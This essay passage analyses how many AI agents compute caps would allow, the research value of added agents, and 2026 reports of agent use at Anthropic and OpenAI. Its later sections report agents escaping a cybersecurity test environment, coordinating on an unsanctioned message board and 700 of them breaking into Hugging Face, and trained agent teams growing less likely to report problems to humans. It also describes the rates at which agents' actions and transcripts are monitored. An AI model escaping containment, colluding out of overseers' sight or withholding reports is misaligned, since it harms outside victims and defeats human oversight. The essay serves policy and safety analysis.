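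The figure of 50 million is an illustration. Amodei introduces it with "say" and doesn't derive it from computing power or any estimate of how many people it takes to dominate the world. News coverage such as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) repeated it. Fifty million is roughly the population of South Korea, which includes children and pensioners, but everyone in Amodei's country works. At ten times human speed, they would do as much thinking as 500 million people.

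Some dangers on his list would need fewer geniuses. A terrorist who wanted help with a weapon would need only a few, and the Nth Country Experiment, which used three physicists, suggests how few might be enough. Military domination or mass unemployment would presumably need a large population. Amodei answers the objection that the geniuses would have no bodies by saying that they could take over existing robots, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the development of new ones. Most people on the Manhattan Project were construction workers and plant operators, so his answer depends on how quickly robots could replace such people. He acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something "strange and alien".

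The low count is a five-hundredth of the 50 million population of Amodei's country. The high count of 6 million is about an eighth, so an operator would need about eight separate systems at the cap to match the country. If AI became three times as efficient each year, the high count for a single system would pass 50 million in about two years.

### The lines on one scale

The table converts each line into the inference cap that would allow that many workers, assuming the brain-based rate of 10^15 FLOP/s per worker. It uses 10,000 for the researchers in *Counting AGIs* and ignores differences in working hours and speed.

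| Line | Headcount | Harm or change in question | Low count as a multiple | Matching cap (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND OC1 and OC2 | 1 | Theft from a poorly defended company | 100,000 | 10^15 |
| RAND OC3 | 10 | Theft by organized criminals | 10,000 | 10^16 |
| RAND OC4 | 100 | Theft by a state | 1,000 | 10^17 |
| RAND OC5 | 1,000 | Theft as a state's top priority | 100 | 10^18 |
| Anthropic's research staff | Up to 3,000 | Automation of one company's AI research | At least 33 | Up to 3 x 10^18 |
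| *Counting AGIs*, researchers | About 10,000 | Much faster AI progress | 10 | 10^19 |
| Amodei's country | 50 million | Domination of other states, economic upheaval | 0.002 | 5 x 10^22 |
| *Counting AGIs*, workforce | 100 million | A doubling of the US workforce | 0.001 | 10^23 |

The thresholds span eight powers of ten, mainly because they refer to different harms. Stealing a file is a single task that a small team can finish. Speeding up a research field means adding to the people already in it, so that threshold rises as the field grows. Dominating other countries or replacing their workers takes a population comparable to theirs. The experts could therefore all be right, and averaging their numbers would make no sense.

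They also assume different skills. RAND's OC5 team has knowledge years ahead of what is public, and Amodei's citizens surpass Nobel Prize winners, but the low count specifies no level of skill. It is a hundred times the OC5 headcount, but that many agents might not be able to carry out even one OC5 operation.

Evidence could in principle correct some of these thresholds. Microsoft's disputed estimate of how many people worked on the SolarWinds intrusion matches the OC5 headcount, while Stuxnet suggests that software for a top-priority operation can take far fewer people. Researchers could also compare past growth in the AI workforce with the speed of progress, but they have no precedent for a country of 50 million geniuses.

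To keep a connected AI workforce smaller than an OC5 team, a regulator would have to cap its computing power at about 10^18 FLOP/s, which is Aguirre's reporting threshold. Under the token-based middle count, the cap would have to be seven times lower, at about 1.4 x 10^17 FLOP/s. By that count, even the 16 chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored could run more than 100 workers, as many as an OC4 team.

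## Models and experiments: what each added worker contributes

Adding workers to a project rarely raises its output in proportion, because new members need instructions, duplicate each other's work and wait for the same decisions. A headcount benchmark ignores this loss. It assumes that if 5,000 people can build frontier AI, 100,000 AI workers of the same ability should get 20 times as much done. Economists who model research usually express the loss with one number, λ (lambda), which lies between 0 and 1. They write research effort as N^λ, where N is the number of workers. At λ = 1, doubling the staff doubles the effort, and at λ = 0, extra workers add nothing. Any value in between implies a parallelization penalty, meaning that output per worker falls as more workers share the same project.

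Published values of λ are mostly judgements, since nobody can rerun a research field with more staff. In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, a forum post about imaginary AI companies whose staff differ in number and speed, 0.4 counts as a strong penalty. Some forecasters use 0.4 as their central guess and others use about 0.55. There may be some evidence for values as low as 0.2, while 0.75 would be a mild penalty. The table shows how much more research effort each worker count under Aguirre's cap would supply than 5,000 people, roughly the staff of Anthropic.

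| λ | Low count (20 times the staff) | Middle count (140 times) | High count (1,200 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 17 |
| 0.55 | 5.2 | 15 | 49 |
| 0.75 | 9.5 | 41 | 200 |
| 1 | 20 | 140 | 1,200 |

At λ = 0.4, 20 times the staff gives only 3.3 times the effort. The penalty also narrows the gap between the ways of counting AI workers, since the high count is 60 times the low one but gives only five times the effort. Uncertainty about λ then matters about as much as uncertainty about the count. For example, 100,000 workers with no penalty would produce more effort than 6 million at λ = 0.4.

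No single λ is likely to hold at every size. At λ = 0.4, 1,000 engineers would achieve as much as one engineer working 16 times as fast, which seems far too pessimistic. The same value makes 1,000 engineers equivalent to 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which is much easier to believe. So a λ that fits a tenfold expansion of an existing laboratory may not fit an expansion from thousands of workers to millions.

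Trammell (2026), who heads economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a constant λ is implausible at the upper end, because the formula would then let technology advance at any speed given a large enough staff. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it with today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

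In his model, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, workers or parallelization technology, his term for the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one example of this technology. Once a project has as many workers as current tools can handle, λ is effectively zero until the tools improve.

Trammell thinks workers have usually been the scarcer of the two. If so, we can learn little from past research data about where the ceiling is. He expects the switch from human to AI researchers to raise the ceiling a lot, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies also share their biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

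### Fewer workers at higher speed

In a count of worker-equivalents, an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person counts as 50 workers, so 2,000 such AIs count the same as 100,000 AIs at human speed. The fast AIs produce more research effort, however, because the parallelization penalty applies to the number of workers and not to their speed. Their advantage is 50^(1−λ), which is about 10 times at λ = 0.4, 2.7 times at λ = 0.75, and disappears with no penalty (λ = 1). The harsher the penalty, the more a count of worker-equivalents understates the research effort of a fast system.

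The summary of the compute forecast in AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, projects that one company will run about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. That is a million workers if we count copies, or 50 million worker-equivalents if we count the amount of thinking. At λ = 0.4, the million fast copies would do about 10 times as much research as 50 million AIs at human speed, so the same number of worker-equivalents can produce very different amounts of research.

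The forecast's detailed table is more modest than its summary. For the last quarter of 2027 it gives 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens a second, or around 320 words, where the summary gives 500. Over the year, the number of copies doubles from 300,000 and their speed nearly doubles. Romeo Dean, who wrote the forecast in April 2025, has AI progress speeding up far more, from 4 to 2,000 times the normal pace, because the copies develop from superhuman programmers into superintelligence. The 2,000 is a guess made for a scenario, but if anything like it happened, a regulator who tracked only headcount would see the workforce double and miss nearly all of the change.

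*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a similar example, in which AI improves its own software by several years' worth of progress. The workforce grows from 30,000 AIs that are as good as top experts and think at 30 times human speed to 30 million much more capable AIs that think at 120 times human speed. Worker-equivalents increase 4,000-fold, but at λ = 0.4 research effort increases only about 63-fold, not counting the AIs' greater ability.

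An operator can use the same hardware to run more AI workers or faster ones. Dean worked out the two extremes for a model with ten trillion weights, running on 1,000 of the custom chips he expected in 2027. Together those chips would have the computing power of 100,000 H100s, which is also the number Aguirre's cap would allow by his rule of thumb.

| Setting | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Tokens a second in total | Relative research effort, λ = 0.4 | Relative research effort, λ = 0.75 |
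|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many slow copies | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million | 1 | 1 |
| Few fast copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million | 2.6 | 0.3 |

Measured in tokens, the fast setting has about a fifteenth of the workforce. It still produces more research when λ is below about 0.56, which is within the range the forecasters guessed. An inspector who saw only the chips couldn't tell which setting the operator had chosen, and a legal limit on the number of agents would push operators towards the fast one. Dean expected companies to choose a setting between the extremes, averaging around 300,000 copies at 20 times human speed. He thought they would favor speed slightly more from 2028, as additional copies became less useful.

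Operators can also spend the same computing on fewer, better workers. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* supposes that the first AI to match top experts costs ten times as much to run as the experts do to employ. If the experts cost $300 an hour, a developer with $15 million worth of computing an hour could run 5,000 such AIs, which would do the work of 20,000 people because they never stop. Earlier estimates had been in the tens or hundreds of millions. If costs then fell 50-fold in a year, the same budget would buy the work of a million people.

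The most capable system in existence could therefore have a small worker count, and a regulator who looked only for large workforces would notice it late. One reader of the post noted that such a system might be only slightly better than experts at deep, sequential thinking but vastly better at work that divides easily.

### Experiments as the scarce input

Speed is an advantage if researchers mostly think, but AI researchers also run experiments, and a training run doesn't finish sooner because its designer thinks faster. The computing power available for experiments therefore limits research output however many workers there are, a limit known as a compute bottleneck. Trammell points out that some of the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or other technical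 advances.

The severity of the bottleneck depends on how well extra labor can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose labor and computing have equal weight in research, and a laboratory gets 20 times as many workers but no more chips. At σ = 2.58, its combined research input rises about eightfold. At σ = 0.5 it rises 1.9-fold, and no number of workers could more than double it. At σ = 0 it doesn't rise at all.

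Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, explain why σ could plausibly be high or low. Researchers with more time to think can choose their experiments more carefully and learn from small ones what would otherwise need a large one. But they eventually have to test their ideas at scale. To see which effect dominates, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the laboratories responded by using far more of it per employee, which suggests that computing and labor can easily replace each other. They estimated σ at 2.58.

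They then replaced raw computing with the number of near-frontier experiments that a laboratory could run, because useful experiments have to grow as models do. They calculated this number by dividing the laboratory's research computing by the computing used to train its models. By that measure, the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet labor's share of spending still fell. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

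The low count could be equivalent to several times Anthropic's staff, or to hardly more than its staff, if both had the same chips. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, and Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. Their staff numbers come from a commercial database that lumps researchers together with sales and operations. That wouldn't bias the estimates if the technical share of staff stayed constant, but at Anthropic, at least, it has since fallen. They also assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that in every year each laboratory used a third as much computing for research as for training. This weakens the second estimate most, because the assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant.

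The value of σ also determines whether λ matters to an intelligence explosion, a runaway in which AI improves its own software without needing new chips. Whitfill and Wu derive the condition φ + λ > 1 for the case where σ is above 1. φ describes how past progress affects the next improvement, and a value below 1 means that each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. With λ at 0.4, φ would have to exceed 0.6, and with λ at 0.75, only 0.25. If σ is below 1, λ has no effect and φ must exceed 1, so ideas would have to get easier to find as algorithms improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

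Trammell doubts that even the easier condition is enough. If parallelization technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, he accepts the usual result. If it lags somewhat, the explosion still comes, but later. If it lags badly, automation raises the growth rate of technology once, but the rate doesn't keep accelerating indefinitely. So he thinks economists need to measure how quickly coordination tools improve, which their standard models have left out.

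*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that computing for experiments could be a strong complement to research labor, but leaves it out to model another bottleneck, the research tasks that only people can do. Greater efficiency increases the AI labor available from each chip, while greater capability shrinks the share of human-only tasks. Because the model treats tasks as complements, with σ between 0 and 1, adding AI workers to the automated tasks helps less and less while people are still doing the rest.

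AI 2027 builds the compute bottleneck into the budget of its fictional company. The share of computing for experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% at the end of 2027, but the share for running AI researchers stops at 6%. Dean thought a higher share for AI researchers would give the company plenty of research labor but too little computing for its experiments, so he expects it to run fewer of them than it could.

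### Coordination and the size of a firm

Companies face the same trade-off between division of labor and coordination, and economists have long used it to explain why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, apply the idea to firms made up of people, AI agents or both. In their main example, output per worker rises as colleagues specialize, then falls as each worker has to keep up with more of the others. Output per worker peaks at a size of 1.75/(1 − y*) − 1, where y* is a coordination score for how well workers build on each other's output.

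Workers with a score of 0.75 do best in a firm of six. A score of 0.97, which the example gives to its best human coordinators, raises the best size to 57. Small improvements beyond that raise it much further, to 1,000 at a score of about 0.998 and 100,000 at 0.99998. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size. Imas and colleagues call the formula a little "ad hoc" and say that their scenarios aren't forecasts, so the exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight. The sudden change near 1 doesn't depend on those numbers, since it also appears in their general model.

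Skill at the work itself does not affect the best team size. More skilled workers produce more at every size, so a better AI model gives no reason to expect larger teams unless it also coordinates better. An AI with the average human score in the example, 0.78, does best in teams of about seven. In a firm of 100,000 such workers, each would produce about a sixth as much as in a team of seven. In very large firms, total output grows roughly as size to the power y*, so y* plays the same part as λ.

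For ordinary goods, an owner can easily avoid this loss by splitting the 100,000 workers into 14,000 teams of seven, since every team adds its own output to the total. Trammell argues that research can't be split this way, because a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* worried that 1,000 AI research groups would have the same 20 insights 50 times over.

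Harmful work can resemble either producing ordinary goods or doing research. Breaking into thousands of separate companies is like producing goods, because each success adds to the damage. Designing one weapon or one better AI model is like research. A headcount benchmark is therefore much more informative about the first kind of harm, where the workers barely need to cooperate.

Imas and colleagues give several reasons why AI might escape the human limits on coordination. People have limited attention, know things they can't put into words, and look after their own careers, whereas copies of one model can share everything they are working on and pursue the same objective. But the copies would also all have the same gaps, so they lack the variety of a mixed team. In one example, coders who write badly and writers who code badly each have a competence of 1.8 on their own, but a balanced team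 of the two scores 5.

They write that whether AI's coordination score will pass 1 is an empirical question. They think today's models still coordinate rather poorly, and cite a study in which multi-agent systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. They also report that Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to what single agents can do over long tasks.

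### Small teams under controlled conditions

Researchers can measure what extra agents add by giving the same task to one agent and to a team. A larger team normally uses more computing, so they have to separate the effect of the extra computing from the effect of teamwork. An inference cap fixes total computing, so experiments that hold computing constant are the closest match to conditions under a cap.

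Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in which agents worked separately, talked to each other, reported to a coordinator, or both talked to each other and reported to a coordinator. The largest gain over the single agent was 81%, on financial analysis with a coordinator. The largest loss was 70%, on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before, and every kind of team did at least 39% worse than the single agent at that game. Teams whose agents could talk to each other did 9% better at web browsing.

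Dividing a fixed budget leaves each agent with less capacity to reason, and agents lose information whenever they summarize their work for others. Teams therefore struggled on tasks that involved many software tools. They also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, since there was little left to gain. Agents that worked separately amplified errors 17-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their results. Kim and colleagues could predict the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but their model explained only 37% of the variation in performance.

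The agents in that study had no special training in teamwork, but Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as an organization in which one agent was chief executive and could hire up to eight specialists. The agents shared files and a message board, and every agent received the same reward for the collective result. With eight hires, the model's score on a set of very difficult mathematical proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. The organization beat the same model working alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 percentage points, but did no better on coding.

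Most of the gain came from using more computing. When Zarov and colleagues let the single agent use as many thinking tokens as the whole organization, it recovered about four fifths of the improvement. Eight agents that never communicated, with a selector choosing among their answers, also reached similar average scores. The organization's main advantage was speed. The researchers calculated that it needed about a third as long as the single agent and just over half as long as the eight separate ones.

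That result gives a rough value for λ. If all nine agents worked throughout and finished three times as fast as one, then 9^λ = 3 and λ is 0.5. This falls between the forecasters' usual guesses, but it comes from one model and short tasks, and the agents may have spent part of the time waiting.

More coordination isn't always better for the people in charge. During the training, the agents almost never agreed to do anything harmful in safety tests, but they became less likely to report a problem to humans in two of the three scenarios, an AI takeover and a cyberattack. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the training never rewarded reporting to outsiders, but they didn't test that explanation.

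*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on team size. It mainly uses ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents get a finished program and its documentation, but not its code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. A lead agent could delegate to workers, each of which saw only its own part of the job. The main tests used three differently priced versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the researchers let costs rise with team size.

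Teams of the strongest model beat a single agent but cost three to seven times as much, and in most arrangements they were also slower. When the lead waited for its workers, the job took about three and a half times as long as with one agent. When the lead kept working in the meantime, with little guidance, the job took only 1.4 times as long, but the score was about six points lower because the lead often acted on partial results or stopped before its workers had finished.

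The value of an extra worker depended on its job. Adding planners, who explored the program's behavior before anyone wrote code, kept improving the score as the team grew. Adding more than four workers to write code didn't help, because they split the program into more files for the lead to fit together. The benefit of adding workers to check the finished program also levelled off at four, because further checks found little new. A lead that delegated only the planning did as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost.

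Planners could also be cheap. A strong lead with weak planners got 47.5% of the gain of an all-strong team for 13.9% of the extra cost, while a team with weak code writers scored lower than the lead working alone. The largest team, a lead with 16 workers, cost 70% less than a uniformly strong team of five but scored 1.4 points lower, so having more agents did not quite make up for their being weaker. On a smaller test where the tasks came with a ready-made outline, Samway and colleagues found that code writers helped most, so the value of planners depends on the job.

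*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from Fred Brooks's book about software projects that slow down as managers add staff. In its tests of agents building applications, the number of tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight and then rose again, while the total kept increasing. Token counts don't measure the quality of the work, but the pattern suggests that coordination starts to burden a team well before it reaches the size of a small company.

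### From sixteen workers to 100,000

Going from one worker to 16 takes four doublings, and going from 16 to 100,000 takes almost 13 more. Over that many doublings, a small error in λ produces a large error in estimated output. If λ stayed at 0.5 throughout, 100,000 workers would do as much as one worker sped up about 300 times. If λ were 0.5 up to 16 workers and 0.2 beyond that, they would match one worker sped up only 23 times. None of the experiments can distinguish these cases.

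The dependence on the type of task probably carries over to larger groups. A planning problem that a few agents solve worse than one, because each step needs the result of the last, won't get easier with 100,000. Workers who do unrelated jobs never need to coordinate, so λ is close to 1 for them at any size and the experiments aren't needed. An operator who assigns a separate team of five to attack each of thousands of targets only has to know how well teams of five perform.

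The team sizes at which improvement stopped are much less likely to carry over to large projects. The researchers chose tasks that a single agent can attempt, and a program small enough for one agent to rebuild has far fewer parts to write or check than a project that employed thousands of people. So a plateau at four or eight workers probably understates how many agents a large project could use.

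Scale also brings problems that small teams don't have. The lead in the coding experiment dealt with all of its workers directly. If one agent can supervise 16 others, an organization of 100,000 needs five layers below the top, and information gets lost at every layer. Kim and colleagues saw errors multiply by more than four in teams with far fewer layers, even with a coordinator checking the work. Nobody has measured what happens to errors that pass through five layers.

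These results may also become outdated quickly. The organization that Zarov and colleagues trained improved its average score from 46.3% to 51.8% during the main part of training, and its agents gradually started appointing team leaders and reviewing each other's work. Two other models used in the same setup did worse than they did alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Better training might therefore raise λ a good deal without changing the number of agents or chips.

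Groups of hundreds of agents have worked outside the laboratory in 2026, but without a control group it is hard to tell what each extra agent added. As a better test, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The group size at which new agents mainly duplicated others' work would show how many agents can be useful with current tools. Repeating the test with better tools would show how fast that number rises.

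## Observed cases: large groups of AI agents at work in 2026

Nobody has yet run the test that Trammell proposes, in which ever larger groups of agents work on the same problem. In 2026, though, AI companies ran thousands of agents for their own purposes and published some figures about them. None of these cases had a control group, and most of the figures come from companies describing their own agents. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

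### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic published this number in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and no outsider has confirmed it. The company had around 5,300 employees, so almost six agents were running for each employee, or about ten for each member of its technical staff.

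The low count of 100,000 also refers to workers active at one time, so one company already runs nearly a third of that number. But its agents don't necessarily form one system under Aguirre's test. Agents that edit the same code could count as one system, and more would as people make fewer changes to what the agents pass to each other.

Thirty thousand agents running day and night would work as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees, 24 times Anthropic's staff. The agents that its employees directed worked about six times as many hours as the employees did. If both figures cover the same agents, the average agent was active about a quarter of the time and spent the rest waiting, perhaps for a long program to finish or for a person to reply. But the figures may cover different agents.

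These agents also appear to be short-lived, judging by the company's monitoring data. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that is one or two in every thousand, which implies 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week. If each transcript records one job on the main platform, the average job lasts three to six minutes. The 30,000 would then be closer to a count of jobs in progress at one time than to a count of employees.

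People check very little of this work for safety. A separate monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked more than 20,000 decisions, about one in 47,000. Human reviewers see about 50 of the highest-priority transcripts a week, or around one in every one or two million transcripts. Employees also watch the agents they are using, but Anthropic hasn't said how closely.

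The number of agents doesn't show what they are working on either. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 12% of the computing that went to research done by AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that this figure is conservative because Anthropic counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. If every agent used the same amount of computing, about 3,600 of the 30,000 would have been working on safety, and judging danger by headcount would make them seem as dangerous as the rest.

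### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic also reported that Claude, its family of AI models, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. "Leads" is Anthropic's term for level 4 on the automation scale in Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_, which divides a frontier laboratory's work into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with nobody involved.

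Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, so roughly two thirds was at level 3. Nothing reached level 5. The 26% does not measure the share of staff that Anthropic could do without, because a human still supervises every task in it.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, using its own models to do the rating. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A model that reads only written records might miss what people settled in spoken conversation, and so give the agents too much credit. That error would less easily explain the rise since February, unless Anthropic changed the rating model in the meantime.

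### Whether progress got faster

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, despite its growing use of agents. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company's estimate that a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, thinks this estimate is far too high. It guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, so a fourfold gain, if real, would already have brought Anthropic close to a doubling.

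In November the non-profit METR published a newer and higher estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

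Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for its recent model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it very tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

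That is slightly less than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The uncertainty is wide enough that the company could be above or below the threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks it has already crossed.

METR's estimate is more independent than Anthropic's index, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic supplied the data and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much", and promised that Anthropic would publish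 its own analysis within weeks. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. It also criticized Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in work that is harder to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look better by comparison.

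Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, those with access to the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

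Figures that Anthropic released in June already showed the gap between individual and company-wide gains. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before, while staff estimated a fourfold gain in their output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that human review of the code had become the bottleneck. Anthropic cited Amdahl's law, a computer science rule that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time, instant code would only double the engineer's output, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

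### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI counts its agents in a different unit, the agent-workday, which is eight hours of one agent running. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organization in mid-August. Before June, there were fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

That ratio amounts to 24,800 agent-hours a day for every 1,000 people, or about 1,000 agents running at once if the work is spread evenly over day and night. By the same measure, Anthropic had almost 6,000 agents for every 1,000 employees. OpenAI may use fewer agents, but the companies may also count waiting agents differently, and OpenAI's figures leave out some of its agent use.

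People also differ widely in how much they use agents, which an average doesn't show. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

OpenAI's data on supervision are more useful for judging what each agent is worth. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, grouped by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. The analysis leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and the agents failed at some others, so people were involved even more often than that share suggests.

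The agents mostly do the work that is easiest to hand over. Writing code was the main use in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs have since grown noticeably. One team stopped holding sessions to help researchers fix their experiments because attendance had declined. High-level planning still makes up a tiny fraction of what the agents write.

OpenAI claims it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers are also each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI's available computing grew a lot over the same period, so the agents may explain only part of the increase. The company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, and it does not estimate its own speed-up.

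### Seven hundred agents against Hugging Face

The best-documented case of harm by a large group of AI agents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of them escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

At OpenAI's request, METR (2026) and Redwood Research investigated the attack and found that roughly 1,200 agents had made contact through an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of those agents, 700 later took part in the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents organized themselves into a hierarchy, in which a lead agent assigned jobs to the others.

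These numbers are more trustworthy than the companies' productivity figures. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report by OpenAI and a separate 91-page report by METR and Redwood. The outside investigators relied on OpenAI for their data, but they saw enough to reconstruct who had talked to whom.

Seven hundred agents are 0.7% of the low count and 0.1% of the middle count. At the brain-based rate of 10^15 FLOP/s each, they would need 7 x 10^17 FLOP/s, which is below even the level at which Aguirre would require a report. MIRI's 16-chip limit would rule out a group of this size, but it wouldn't apply to a laboratory that had declared its chips. A group that neither proposal would prevent in a declared laboratory can therefore do serious harm.

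The attack also shows a problem with capping the number of agents in each connected system. OpenAI was nominally running tens of thousands of separate one-agent systems, but 1,200 of them became one system without any decision by the company. A regulator relying on the company's description of its agents would have had the wrong headcount during the attack.

It is much less clear what a larger group would have done. The low count is about 140 times the number of attackers, but to do 140 times as much harm, that many agents would have had to find victims besides Hugging Face. Nobody knows how many of the 700 were necessary. Human teams of a few dozen or fewer have carried out damaging cyber operations, so some of the agents may have added nothing.

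The number of agents launched is also a poor predictor of how many join in. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents found the others and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. A test a hundred times larger might have produced one enormous group, several groups that got in each other's way, or another group of about the same size, and one incident isn't enough to tell which is most likely.

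OpenAI's response suggests that restricting particular agents may only move the computing elsewhere. In August the company tightened security for Astra, its most capable model. In the following week, researchers cut the computing they allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing went to other models. OpenAI attributes this to researchers finding other uses for the chips. A cap on each system could have a similar effect if an operator started more systems.

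### Code written and software released

In 2026 one engineer and about 50 agent workflows ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, to another programming language in 11 days. A workflow is a series of steps that one or more agents carry out, so the number of agents may not have been 50. If each workflow had kept one agent busy around the clock, the total would be 13,200 hours, or more than six years of full-time work by one person. These figures are also self-reported, because Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and only the people who ran the port could have counted its workflows.

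Porting software suits agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one must do, and the developers can run the same tests on both. Different agents can also work on many of the parts. Nobody has to decide what users want, a kind of judgement that OpenAI's researchers still mostly make themselves. The new program does what the old one did, though it may be faster or easier to maintain.

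Economists have looked for the same gap between activity and results among software developers more widely. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Someone still has to review the code and decide that it is ready, much as at Anthropic.

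Releases are a crude measure, since one release can contain far more than another. The gap may also narrow once developers have had time to reorganize their work around new tools. Still, the study is independent of the companies that sell the tools, unlike most of the evidence here.

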